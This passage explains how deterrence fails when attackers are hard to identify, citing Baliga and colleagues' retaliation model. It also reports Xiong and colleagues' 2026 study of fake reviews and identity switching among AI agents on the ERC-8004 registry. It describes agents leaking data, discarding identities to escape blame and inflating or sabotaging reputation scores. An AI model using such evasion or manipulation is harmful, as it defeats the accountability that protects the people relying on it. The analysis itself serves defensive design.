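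An attacker weighs the gain from attacking against the extra risk of retaliation. The risk of mistaken retaliation doesn't deter an attack, because an agent faces that risk whether or not it attacks. False claims weakened the deposit for the same reason.

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become bolder because the defender is less likely to suspect them. Suppose A and B have the same number of chances to attack, there are no false alarms, and the evidence points to the right attacker 80 percent of the time. The defender retaliates only if it is more than 60 percent sure who attacked.

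| | A attacks in | B attacks in | Chance that B is guilty when the evidence points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% of chances | 10% of chances | 80% |
| A becomes more aggressive | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| B takes advantage | 40% | 15% | 60% |

At first the defender retaliates against B whenever the evidence points to B. Once A attacks more often, many of the attacks that look like B's are really A's, so the defender can no longer justify retaliating. B can then raise its own attack rate to 15 percent before the defender has reason to retaliate again.

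This spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before. Baliga and colleagues proved that the model always has exactly one equilibrium. They also argued against focusing too heavily on the most aggressive attackers, since the others could then hide their own attacks among theirs. Extra retaliation is most useful against attackers who are easy to identify and respond strongly to the threat.

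Better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, the defender has to be 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first, a third of the first attacker's attacks go unnoticed, and one kind of evidence can come only from the second attacker. A new sensor then detects the missed attacks, but they produce that same kind of evidence. The defender can no longer be sure enough to retaliate against the second attacker, so the second attacker attacks more often. This makes the evidence against the first attacker less certain too. In the end, both attack at every opportunity and the defender never retaliates.

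An attacker may also create this confusion on purpose. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence had attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. AI agents that share models, tools and cloud providers could be even harder to tell apart. If a company's contractor has hired three other agents, the company may know that one of the three leaked a file but not know whose deposit to claim.

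In the model, a defender suffers fewer attacks if it can commit in advance to rules for retaliation. It shouldn't commit to retaliating more after every kind of evidence, because some kinds too often implicate the innocent. A deposit contract can provide such a commitment by stating beforehand what evidence is enough. Light penalties can weaken deterrence in the model, because a defender with a milder option may use it when it would otherwise have retaliated more strongly. Baliga and colleagues illustrated these results with real incidents but did not test them statistically.

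### Agents that can start again under a new name

Even if a victim correctly identifies the agent that cheated it, that agent may have already abandoned its identity. A good reputation deters cheating only if it is expensive to replace. Suppose an agent expects its reputation to bring in 200 from future deals. If it could build an equally good reputation under a new name for 5, being caught would cost it only 5, so it would cheat for a gain of 90.

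Prices are far lower than that on ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register an AI agent and review other people's agents. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registry's records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
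| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source. Strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange might also match, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine. But at least 98.7 percent of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

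One fake review is often enough to distort an agent's score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and individual scores have almost no size limit. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. An attacker could therefore ruin an honest agent's reputation as easily as it could invent a good one for a cheat. Agent identities are also transferable, so a cheat could buy one with a good record.

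Little money seems to have depended on these scores so far. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on a false reputation.

They recommended accepting only reviews that follow a verified payment or task, limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source, and requiring reviewers to put up a deposit that they lose if a review proves false. A deposit from the agent itself works even if nobody can trace its owner, because each new identity needs a new deposit. But an honest newcomer may not have 100 to lock away for a deal that earns it 10. An insurer or an established company could put up the deposit instead, though it would need its own way to tell honest newcomers from cheats who have changed their names.
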